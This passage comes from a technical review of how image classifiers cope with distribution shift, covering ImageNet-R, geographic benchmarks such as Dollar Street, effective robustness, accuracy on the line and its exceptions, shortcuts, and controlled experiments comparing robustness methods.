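The clothing data also has problems. According to the text, the models were trained on side and back views and tested on front views as a shift, but the results table lists "Side/Back" as a shifted test set. One of the two must be wrong. (The label for hidden garments also differs, but only in wording, with "minimal" in the text and "Slight/None" in the table.) The appendix lists eight sizes for nine test sets, so it is unclear how many pictures some scores are based on. The baseline also scored higher with large zoom (73.3) than with medium zoom (48.7), although large zoom is further from the training data. The two sets contain different pictures, and the medium-zoom ones may be harder.

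The results were more consistent on corrupted pictures. Larger models, self-attention, augmentation and pretraining all helped on both ImageNet-C and the real blurry photographs. DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error rate on the blurry photographs. On ImageNet-C it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 19% and beat a larger network pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. The abstract's claim that the new method outperforms models with 1,000 times more labelled data refers to ImageNet-C and does not hold for ImageNet-R, where the Instagram network did far better.

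### The verdicts and their weak points

Hendrycks and colleagues give each family of methods a plus or a minus on four test sets, in a summary they call highly simplified. Larger models, data augmentation, self-attention and pretraining all get a plus on ImageNet-C and the real blurry photographs, and a minus on the clothing images. They differ only on ImageNet-R, where larger models and data augmentation get a plus and the other two get a minus.

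A minus can mean evidence against a method or only a lack of evidence for it, which matters to anyone deciding whether the method is safe to use. In the table above, none of the six minus signs marks a result worse than the baseline. Pretraining gets a minus on the clothing dataset even though it had the best average score there, because its gain was no larger than its in-distribution gain. Three of the augmentations raised the error rate on the French shop fronts, but the summary leaves that dataset out.

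The pluses are not all independent. ImageNet-C includes synthetic blur, so a method that is robust to blur could get a plus on both ImageNet-C and the blurry photographs.

The shop-front experiments tested only data augmentation. The researchers could keep each copy of the dataset for just 30 days, and they did not test larger models, self-attention or pretraining on it. They write in their conclusion that larger models and augmentation both "helped little for geographic shifts", but the shop-front results give no evidence either way about larger models. The failure on French shops was shown only for four augmentations of one network, on one pair of regions.

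They reached these conclusions about the three general hypotheses:

- **Texture.** ImageNet-R supports the hypothesis, because standard networks did badly when textures changed and augmentations that disrupt texture recovered some of the accuracy. The French result shows that texture is not the whole of robustness.
- **Accuracy.** ID accuracy is a strong predictor of OOD accuracy but does not settle it. DeepAugment with AugMix did slightly worse than the baseline on ordinary photographs and much better on renditions.
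- **No transfer.** The gains on ImageNet-R and the blurry photographs contradict the claim that synthetic remedies cannot help on natural shifts.

The 10.7-point improvement on ImageNet-R is a clear counterexample to the no-transfer hypothesis, but it supports the texture hypothesis less strongly, for the reasons given earlier.

Whether pretraining appears to help depends on which pretraining data are counted. In the appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues report that Instagram pretraining cut the ImageNet-R error rate from 57.5% to 24.2%. (They describe this as a gain of 37.5%, but the difference is 33.3 percentage points.) They set the result aside because Instagram contains renditions, whereas ImageNet excludes them. This is reasonable for measuring how well a model handles styles it has never seen, but a developer who needs a model to recognise cartoons would still choose the Instagram network.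 The result also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the renditions, because the researchers had no Instagram network trained without them.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" recommends testing ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Neither test isolates geography, the shift on which the paper's own methods did worst.

### Renditions and geography in newer models

The networks in the 2020 study are small and old by current standards, and error rates on ImageNet-R have since fallen far. The best ResNet-50 in that study identified 46.8% of the renditions. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image model that learned from pictures without labels or captions. With a simple classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, it identified 91.1%. SigLIP 2 and PE, two models that learned from pictures and text, reached 92.2%.

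General-purpose chatbots performed worse than these specialised models in 2025. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, asked each chatbot to choose from a list of possible classes. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on ImageNet-R, Gemini 2.0 Flash 82.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 70.4%, against 95.5% for the best specialised model. All three chatbots have had several successors, so current chatbots would probably score well above these figures.

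All the best scores on ImageNet-R now come from models with pretraining, which hardly helped in the main 2020 comparison. However, much of the newer pretraining uses very large collections of web images, which are likely to include paintings, cartoons and toys, so ImageNet-R may no longer be much of a shift for models trained on them.

Progress on geography has been slower. The usual test is Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household objects from homes around the world. The version used in *DINOv2* (2023) has 16,073 pictures from 289 households in 54 countries. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on Dollar Street and several standard test sets. For each test set, they fitted a line relating accuracy on that set to accuracy on ImageNet. One extra point on ImageNet went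 with 1.50 extra points on the renditions in ImageNet-R but only 0.53 on Dollar Street, a 2.8-fold difference.

Richards and colleagues also found that the gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. This is partly because a model that recognises very little anywhere cannot have a large gap between regions. The increase was much smaller between ResNets and the best CLIP model, whose average gaps were 14.5 and 17.0 points. On GeoDE, another worldwide collection of object pictures, better scores on standard tests did not predict a smaller regional gap.

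*DINOv3* has results on both kinds of shift for two generations of the same family of models. The table converts them to error rates.

| Test | DINOv2 error | DINOv3 error | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 18.9% | 8.9% | 53% |
| Dollar Street, Europe | 10.3% | 9.3% | 10% |
| Dollar Street, Africa | 26.0% | 23.3% | 10% |
| Dollar Street, low-income homes | 32.6% | 30.4% | 7% |
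| Dollar Street, high-income homes | 9.5% | 9.1% | 4% |

The newer model made less than half as many errors on renditions but only about a tenth fewer on African homes. The gap between Europe and Africa narrowed from 15.7 to 14.0 points, but both models made about 2.5 times as many errors on African pictures as on European ones. An older model, SEERv2, had a gap of 19.7 points, so the gap is shrinking slowly in this series, whereas it grew in the 2023 comparison. The two DINO models differ in size as well as in training, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

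Figures from different papers are hard to combine. *DINOv2* reports a 25.7% drop from Europe to Africa for its model, but the accuracies *DINOv3* reports for the same model imply a relative drop of 17.5%.

Accuracy also varies widely between geographic test sets. In *SigLIP 2* (2025), a model without any extra training on the task scored 55.4% on Dollar Street and 95.1% on GeoDE. The previous version of the same size had scored 52.9% and 94.3%. Someone who saw only the GeoDE scores might think the problem was nearly solved. Some of the difference between the test sets may have little to do with geography. Richards and colleagues count 96 classes in Dollar Street and 40 in GeoDE, and researchers usually translate Dollar Street's categories into ImageNet classes, which may not match exactly. A worldwide average can also hide a gap between regions.

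More data of the same kind may not help much. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that error on GeoDE fell from 6.0% to 4.9% when pretraining data grew from 1 billion to 10 billion examples, but only to 4.8% at 100 billion.

There is some evidence that robustness to renditions and robustness to geography go together. Without using any shifted data, Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, scored 27 ImageNet models by how similar their outputs were for two photographs of the same class, compared with photographs of different classes. The score ranked the models in nearly the same order as their accuracy on each of five shifted test sets, including ImageNet-R and Dollar Street, with rank correlations of at least 0.905. After the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy, the correlations were still 0.804 for Dollar Street and 0.700 for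 ImageNet-R. A model that is better than its rivals on renditions therefore tends to be better on household objects too. Progress on geography can still be slow, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the improvements.

The ranking of models can change completely when the task changes along with the place. *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) predicts commuting from satellite images and census data, and tests models trained on another continent in the United Kingdom without retraining. With no local census data, two models built on geographic information, AlphaEarth and SatCLIP, scored 0.515 and 0.513. DINOv3 came last with 0.330, despite its strong results on ImageNet-R. Predicting commuting is very different from naming objects, so this result is more a warning against choosing a model by its ImageNet-R score than a measurement of the same geographic gap.

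Tests of cultural knowledge also show regional differences. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 95.26% of picture questions about China and 67.38% of those about Algeria. A model can fail such a question because it doesn't know a local custom, even if it recognises every object in the picture.

Uneven training data are a likely cause of the gap in object recognition. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined captions for 20 common things, such as houses and roads, in three large collections of pictures with text. In Re-LAION2B-en, an English-language collection, 77.2% of the captions that specified a location came from 15 countries. These counts do not show that the imbalance causes the errors, and many captions name no place.

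An early experiment by Richards and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They retrained only a model's last layer, which turns features into an answer, on more geographically representative pictures. This reduced the regional gap on both Dollar Street and GeoDE by more than two-thirds. Apparently, the model's features already contained much of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the last layer had learned to use it mainly for homes common in the training data.

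## Comparisons of many existing models

If models that handle one shift well usually handle others well too, then robustness is closer to one quantity than to many, and a few test sets would be enough to measure it. The best support for this view comes from studies that run large numbers of existing models through the same tests. Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, about a billion predictions in all. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness method and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set. (These counts add up to 194.)

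Seven of the tests were natural shifts. Three of these were ImageNetV2; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The other four used video frames. Two measured ordinary accuracy on single frames, and two measured consistency by scoring each model on the worst of several nearly identical frames. Most of the remaining conditions were synthetic, such as corrupted or repainted pictures and adversarial examples (the misleading pictures used in adversarial training).

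### Effective and relative robustness

To measure effective robustness on a shifted test set, Taori and colleagues first estimate the OOD accuracy to expect from a model with a given ID accuracy. They plot the two accuracies of every standard model and fit a straight line, after converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)). This conversion stretches the top of the scale, where each extra point is harder to gain. The fitted line gives a baseline β(x), the expected OOD accuracy of a model whose ID accuracy is x. The effective robustness of a model f is

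ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is ID accuracy and acc₂ is OOD accuracy. A standard model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

Relative robustness compares a model f′, which uses a robustness method, with the model f from which it was made:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

In the example from the introduction, model A falls from 80% to 75% under the shift and model B from 90% to 76%. Suppose the baseline for effective robustness is that standard models with 80% ID accuracy average 68% on the shifted set, and those with 90% average 81%. Then ρ(A) = 75 − 68 = 7 points and ρ(B) = 76 − 81 = −5 points. Now suppose someone made A by applying a robustness method to B. The method raised effective robustness by 12 points, but τ(A) = 75 − 76 = −1, so A is slightly less accurate than B on shifted data. Taori and colleagues say that a useful method should score above zero on both measures.

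Adversarial training had this problem on the video consistency tests. On one set of videos, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness, because adversarial training had greatly lowered their accuracy even without the shift.

### Results from the 204 models

ID accuracy closely predicted OOD accuracy for the standard models. The fitted line explained almost all the variation in OOD accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00 after rounding), 95% on ObjectNet and on one set of video frames, and 83% on the other set of video frames. ImageNet-A was different because of how its makers chose the photographs. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

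Most robustness methods gave models little effective robustness on natural shifts, even when they helped on synthetic ones. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with accuracy on corrupted pictures and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial examples. Taori and colleagues concluded that synthetic tests are at most a weak guide to natural shifts.

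However, the correlations depend heavily on which natural shift is tested. In the paper's appendix, average accuracy on corrupted pictures has a correlation of 0.06 with effective robustness on ObjectNet, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the four video tests. For robustness to adversarial examples, the correlation reaches 0.84 on one of the consistency tests. A correlation is also hard to find on ImageNetV2, because most models' effective robustness there is within about two points of zero and sampling error alone can be close to one point.

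Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not always help. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. An EfficientNet that used JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, had 1.1, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection had −0.23.

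Taori and colleagues also trained models on subsets of ImageNet, with as little as a thirty-second of the images or an eighth of the classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness did not change. This suggests that the benefit of the larger datasets comes from different data rather than more data of the same kind, although the experiment covered only datasets smaller than ImageNet.

### Accuracy on the line

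In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern well beyond ImageNet, using more than 3,000 trained models. They again fitted straight lines to rescaled accuracies. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD performance that the line explains. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 is a later reproduction of it.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
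|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| fMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, old methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as modern networks. Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of training data only moved it along that line.

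These results are the main reason to treat robustness as nearly one quantity. If ID accuracy almost determines OOD accuracy on many shifts, developers can improve on all of them by raising ID accuracy, and testing each shift separately adds little. Miller and colleagues are more cautious, saying it is unclear whether raising ID accuracy is the only way, or even the best way, to raise OOD accuracy.

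Scores on two shifted tests can also rise and fall together only because both follow ID accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, therefore measures the correlation that remains after removing the effect of ID performance. Suppose that two OOD scores each have a correlation of 0.95 with ID accuracy and 0.90 with each other. The remaining, or partial, correlation is

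(0.90 − 0.95 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ −0.03

In this invented case, the two kinds of robustness have nothing in common apart from general accuracy.

Miller and colleagues also give a simple model in which the line appears. There are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the data for class y are spread evenly around a mean yμ with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier that looks along a direction θ of length 1 has ID accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift rescales the mean by a, adds b times a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by c. Applying the inverse of Φ to both accuracies gives

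Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (a/c) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (b/cσ) × (θ·Δ)

The last term pushes a classifier off the line. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is close to zero and every classifier falls near a line with slope a/c. With a = 0.7 and c = 1, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy gets about 87.5% under the shift, and one with 80% gets about 72%.

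The derivation requires Δ to be independent of the classifier. Pretraining can violate this if the extra data contain information about the shift. The linear relationship can also break down if the shift changes the shape of the spread as well as its size. Miller and colleagues tested this second prediction by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. Noise spread equally in all directions gave an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93.

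The tumour dataset Camelyon17 was another exception. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Another version of iWildCam, with a different split between training and ID test pictures, also gave a less regular pattern.

### Weak and inverse correlations

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, found that a clear linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is not typical. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 ImageNet-pretrained networks, spanning nine architectures, and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy. On others, models with nearly the same ID accuracy had very different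 OOD accuracies, every model did badly on the OOD data, or there was no visible relationship.

Among models with nearly equal ID accuracy, the best on one pair of datasets were often not the best on another, and the order seemed largely random. This is evidence against a single underlying robustness. Of the measures available from ID data alone, ID accuracy best predicted OOD accuracy. Accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task predicted it even better and added information beyond ID accuracy.

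Wenzel and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for many correlated measurements. One factor accounted for accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial pictures, and a separate factor appeared only in the OOD measurements. This result supports Taori and colleagues' view that corrupted pictures are a poor substitute for natural shifts. However, Wenzel and colleagues averaged each model's results over the OOD datasets before looking for factors, so the analysis does not show that robustness to natural shifts is a single quantity.

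Wenzel and colleagues never found a negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, and they concluded that maximising ID accuracy is still a good strategy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) did find negative correlations in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, and they argue that earlier studies missed them because of the models they chose.

Teney and colleagues ran their main experiment on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training, and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained models in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the models in each group to rely on different features. For most of the ten networks, the models trained without the penalty covered a narrow range of ID accuracy, and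 within it OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. The models trained with the penalty extended this falling line. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained without the penalty for ten passes, and plotted all ten networks together, the falling lines were no longer visible and the points formed a vertical line, like those Wenzel and colleagues had seen.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, of varying strength, on four of five other datasets. If a test set has this pattern, choosing models by ID accuracy will miss the ones that do best under the shift. Many of the extra models in the Camelyon17 experiment came from a procedure designed to produce unusual models, so the experiment is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how often a developer would encounter it.

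*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one set of conditions that produces a falling line: some training labels are wrong, the network learns the training data perfectly, including those labels, and the data contain many features irrelevant to the task. To fit a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details. Suppose the useful features favour the right answer by 3 units, and the network gives a weight of 0.05 to each of 100 irrelevant features. A shift that moves each irrelevant feature by one unit in the harmful direction changes the total by 5 units, which makes the answer wrong.

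Sanyal and colleagues compared in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on a version of fMoW in which world region was artificially linked to the label. They added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that fitted the noisy labels perfectly, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Among those that did not fit them completely, the correlation was positive but weaker. The correlation was also positive without the noise, so the artificial link alone did not make it negative. In a simulation with noisy labels, more training data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The noise rate in the fMoW experiment was very high, so the experiment gives little evidence about milder cases.

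The result can also depend on the metric. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for studying data from several sources, reports tests in which the link between source and label changes. Accuracy on the worst-performing group in ID data did not reliably predict the same metric under the shift, although the comparison covered only five training runs. The size of the shift was a much better predictor.

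### Can a test set on the line reveal shortcuts?

A shortcut should raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, so the rising lines seem to suggest that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. But Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the test sets are unsuitable for detecting shortcuts. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed the line.

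Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives the example of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many patients with the condition already had a chest tube, inserted as treatment after diagnosis, and the model relied on the tube. Suppose a researcher tests many such models at a second hospital where tubes are just as common among these patients. The shortcut still works there, so models that use it will do well on both sets of X-rays, and the results will form a rising line. To reveal the problem, the researcher would need X-rays taken before treatment.

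This may help explain why domain-generalization algorithms so rarely beat ERM. If shortcuts do no harm on a test set, ignoring them won't improve an algorithm's score. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritize test sets that don't show accuracy on the line. But if shortcuts still work under most real shifts, a collection chosen this way would exaggerate how often they do harm.

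Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for harmful shortcuts inside test sets where in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy are strongly correlated across models. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which shifted examples each one got right. They then searched for a subset of examples on which ID and OOD accuracy had the lowest possible correlation, and checked the result on models that the search had not used.

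On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the overall correlation was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of these images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a collection of online comments, but only 6% of a set of sketches.

The line can rise even when the data contains a large subset of this kind, if accuracy varies more on the remaining examples. Suppose model A has an ID accuracy of 80% and model B 90%. On three quarters of the shifted pictures, A scores 60% and B 58%, and on the rest A scores 50% and B 90%. Overall, A gets 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 50 = 57.5% and B gets 0.75 × 58 + 0.25 × 90 = 66%, although B is less accurate on three quarters of the pictures.

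A search through thousands of examples might find such a subset in any dataset, but random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the search was not simply collecting hard or mislabelled cases. The subsets also made some medical sense, since models that did better on the X-rays overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area. But the models used for checking saw the same examples and came from the same families as those used in the search, so they probably shared many mistakes. The results are good evidence that more accurate models do worse on some kinds of image, but weaker evidence that shortcuts are the reason. Salaudeen and colleagues say in the preprint's abstract that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of pooling different examples,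 but in the published version they say only that it "can be".

### The dispute over ImageNet-R

Taori and colleagues disagreed with Hendrycks and colleagues about whether synthetic methods help on natural shifts, but the two groups' measurements agree. After Hendrycks and colleagues released ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues added it to their tests. They found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on a ResNet-50 and 11.2 on the larger ResNeXt-101. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that the same combination cut a ResNet-50's error rate by 10.7 points. The figures are close because the method barely changes accuracy on ordinary photographs, so calculating effective robustness subtracts little from the raw gain.

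Hendrycks and colleagues treat DeepAugment's gain on ImageNet-R as a counterexample to the no-transfer hypothesis. Taori and colleagues see the ImageNet-R results as following the same broad pattern as their other tests. The largest gains on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, came from models trained on extra data, and DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

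Taori and colleagues claimed only that there is "often little to no transfer", so the gain does not refute them. How often this happens depends on which natural shifts researchers test. Taori and colleagues' original seven shifts contained photographs and video frames but no drawings or paintings, so they left out the kind of shift on which DeepAugment works best.

Two further results on ImageNet-R support Hendrycks and colleagues. An adversarially trained network with added denoising modules had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so a second synthetic method also helped there. Among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R, though the correlation was only 0.35 across all the non-standard models.

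### CLIP without renditions

Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the gains on ImageNet-R from extra training data may come from renditions in that data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this explanation for CLIP.

They started with about 200 million web pictures and labelled 19,000 of them by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to whether fine texture was intact. They used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the pictures in each group would belong there. The natural group had 57 million pictures and the rendition group had 16 million, so at least 7.9% of the collection were renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on training sets of equal size and tested it on cleaned versions of the usual test sets.

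| Training set of 57 million pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random web pictures | 36.99% | 39.58% |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training data contained none. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a similar ratio with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, and say that performance fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet. The sorting also removed many ambiguous images, which might have been useful for other reasons, so the second row of the table matters. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy.

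CLIP's apparent robustness to artworks therefore came mostly from having seen artworks. Natural images also helped somewhat, since models that had seen more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Removing renditions left CLIP's effective robustness about the same on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs, so the experiment doesn't explain CLIP's advantage on those datasets.

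### Limits of comparing existing models

Mayilvahanan and colleagues could attribute the difference to renditions because they changed the training pictures and kept the network and training procedure the same. Existing models usually differ in many ways at once. For example, the EfficientNet and the ResNet-101 that both used JFT-300M had different effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but they also differ in architecture, size and training method, any of which could be the reason.

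Existing models are not a random sample either. Researchers usually publish models that do well on standard tests, so a model with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy might never appear in a comparison. Many of the 204 models are also closely related, such as versions of ResNet, so the full set provides less evidence than 204 independent models would.

Effective robustness has a related weakness, because it depends on the models that define the baseline. These are usually trained on ImageNet, so their ImageNet accuracy is in-distribution accuracy. That isn't true of a model trained on web pictures, and if it scores above the baseline, this may mean only that its training data suited the shifted test better.

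A correlation across models also does not show whether improving one property would improve the other. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on artificially brightened pictures was among the better predictors of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, yet models trained on such pictures gained no substantial effective robustness there. Another model, trained on pictures with altered colour saturation, lost only 1 point of accuracy on test pictures with altered saturation, while a baseline model lost 12. On the video consistency tests, it lost 18 points and the baseline lost 19.

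## Controlled experiments with separate and combined shifts

Researchers can avoid most of the confounding in comparisons of existing models by training all the models themselves on shifts they have constructed or measured. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods to see which worked under three separate kinds of shift. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) divided existing datasets into two groups by their kind of shift and compared ERM with 15 specialised algorithms on each group. Jeon and colleagues combined several kinds of shift in the same data and trained over 100,000 models to test 26 algorithms. The three teams appear to disagree about whether a method that helps under one kind of shift will also help under another.

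### Three shifts made from coloured shapes

Wiles and colleagues explain their shifts with dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes. The shapes are ellipses, hearts and squares, which the researchers coloured red, green or blue. The model has to name the shape, so colour is a factor it should ignore. The test set contains all nine combinations equally often, and the shifts come from changes to the training set:

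- **Spurious correlation.** Colour goes with shape. For example, nearly all ellipses are red, nearly all hearts green and nearly all squares blue.
- **Low-data drift.** One colour is rare. The training set has plenty of red and green shapes but only a handful of blue ones.
- **Unseen-data shift.** One colour is missing. The model meets its first blue shape in the test.

Under a spurious correlation, at least one training picture has to break the pattern. If every ellipse were red, every heart green and every square blue, the data would fit naming colours as well as naming shapes. Under an unseen-data shift, where some colours are missing from training, the training set still has to contain at least two colours so that the model has a chance to learn that colour doesn't matter.

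Wiles and colleagues call these shifts the building blocks of more complex ones. Their argument rests on splitting the probability of each combination in two:

p(shape, colour) = p(colour) × p(shape | colour)

The first term is how common each colour is, and the second is how common each shape is among pictures of that colour. Low-data drift and unseen-data shift change the first term, while a spurious correlation changes the second. In the test set, a blue square has probability 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%. If only 6% of the training pictures are blue and 90% of those are squares, the probability in the training set is 0.06 × 0.9 = 5.4%, and the training set has both a low-data drift and a spurious correlation. Any joint probability splits in this way, so changes to the two terms can produce any possible mixture of shapes and colours. With a third factor, such as background, colour might predict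 shape only when the background is dark, and none of the three definitions describes that case by itself.

The study used three other collections of images of simple objects (MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB) and two datasets of real images, Camelyon17 and iWildCam. For the unseen-data shift, the researchers kept the original split of the real images into old and new hospitals or camera locations. They constructed the other two shifts themselves. To create a spurious correlation in Camelyon17, they took nearly all the tumour images from some hospitals and nearly all the healthy ones from the others. In iWildCam, they paired each animal with the location where it appeared most often.

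### Which methods worked under which shift

The baseline was a standard ResNet without pretraining or augmentation. Wiles and colleagues sampled the rarer parts of the training data more often, so the baseline differed slightly from plain ERM. The table shows which methods did best in the combined results from all six datasets.

| Shift | Best overall | Also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Learned augmentation | Pretraining, standard augmentation |
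| Low-data drift | Pretraining | Learned augmentation, standard augmentation, most domain-generalization algorithms |
| Unseen-data shift | Pretraining and standard augmentation | Learned augmentation, other augmentations, DANN |

Standard augmentation here means random crops and colour jitter (random changes to a picture's colours). DANN is a domain-generalization algorithm that trains the network to produce features from which a second network cannot predict the input's domain.

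Learned augmentation uses an image-generating network to change one factor and leave the rest of the picture alone, such as turning a red ellipse blue. The researchers used it to make every colour equally common in the training data, which removes the link between colour and shape. Unlike pretraining, the method requires a colour label for every training picture. These labels can't fully explain its lead, because the domain-generalization algorithms used the same labels and gained less. Its advantage is smaller under unseen-data shift because a network trained without blue examples cannot learn to make objects blue.

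These rankings combine results from datasets on which the best method often differed. Under unseen-data shift, pretraining did best on the four collections of simple objects, and augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17. On iWildCam, a vision transformer and a small fully connected network, both with different architectures from the baseline's, did best.

The clearest example is colour jitter, which was essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, where colour was the factor that changed, but lowered accuracy on the stained tissue in Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues then tested the individual operations of RandAugment, a method that applies several randomly chosen operations to each picture, under unseen-data shift. No operation gave a large gain on every dataset. Inverting a picture's colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt performance on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam.

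The result also changed when the researchers swapped the label and the other factor. In their usual dSprites test, models named shapes, and one colour was missing from training. In the swapped version, models named colours, and some shapes were missing. Every method then scored close to 100%. Both versions tested an unseen-data shift, so the kind of shift alone does not determine how hard a test will be. Difficulty also depends on how easily a network can learn the label compared with the factor that changes.

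When Wiles and colleagues reduced the amount of training data, hand-designed augmentations did poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation still helped. The ranking of methods stayed fairly stable when the researchers added more wrong labels. They advise starting with augmentations that imitate an expected change, and using pretraining. They found no way to choose the best method from the dataset alone.

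### Which baseline the methods had to beat

Wiles and colleagues present their results as progress over ERM and contrast them with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that no specialised algorithm clearly beat it. The two findings are compatible because the baselines were different.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with DomainBed, their software for comparing domain-generalization algorithms. For each algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times. When they chose settings using data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets, and CORAL, the best specialised algorithm, averaged 67.2%. Their version of ERM also beat the best published results on all four datasets where they made that comparison. On PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, their ERM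 scored 85.7%, and the previous best was 84.5%.

Except on the two digit datasets, this version of ERM started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained on randomly cropped and recoloured pictures, so it already included the two methods that did well in the other study. Pretraining and augmentation help a lot when a network has neither, but adding a domain-generalization algorithm on top of them usually helps little. Wiles and colleagues also found that domain-generalization algorithms were rarely much better than hand-designed augmentation.

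A method with an average close to ERM's can still differ greatly from ERM on individual datasets. MMD, which makes the distribution of a network's features similar across domains, averaged 66.8%. It was 2.1 points above ERM on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, and 1.8 points below on DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, drawings and paintings. Group DRO was 7.5 points below ERM on DomainNet but within two points of it on every other dataset.

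### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues argue that the datasets contain two kinds of shift and that most algorithms are suited to at most one, which may explain these mixed results. In a diversity shift, some features appear in only the training data or only the test data, such as a drawing style that is absent from training. A correlation shift changes the link between a feature and the label.

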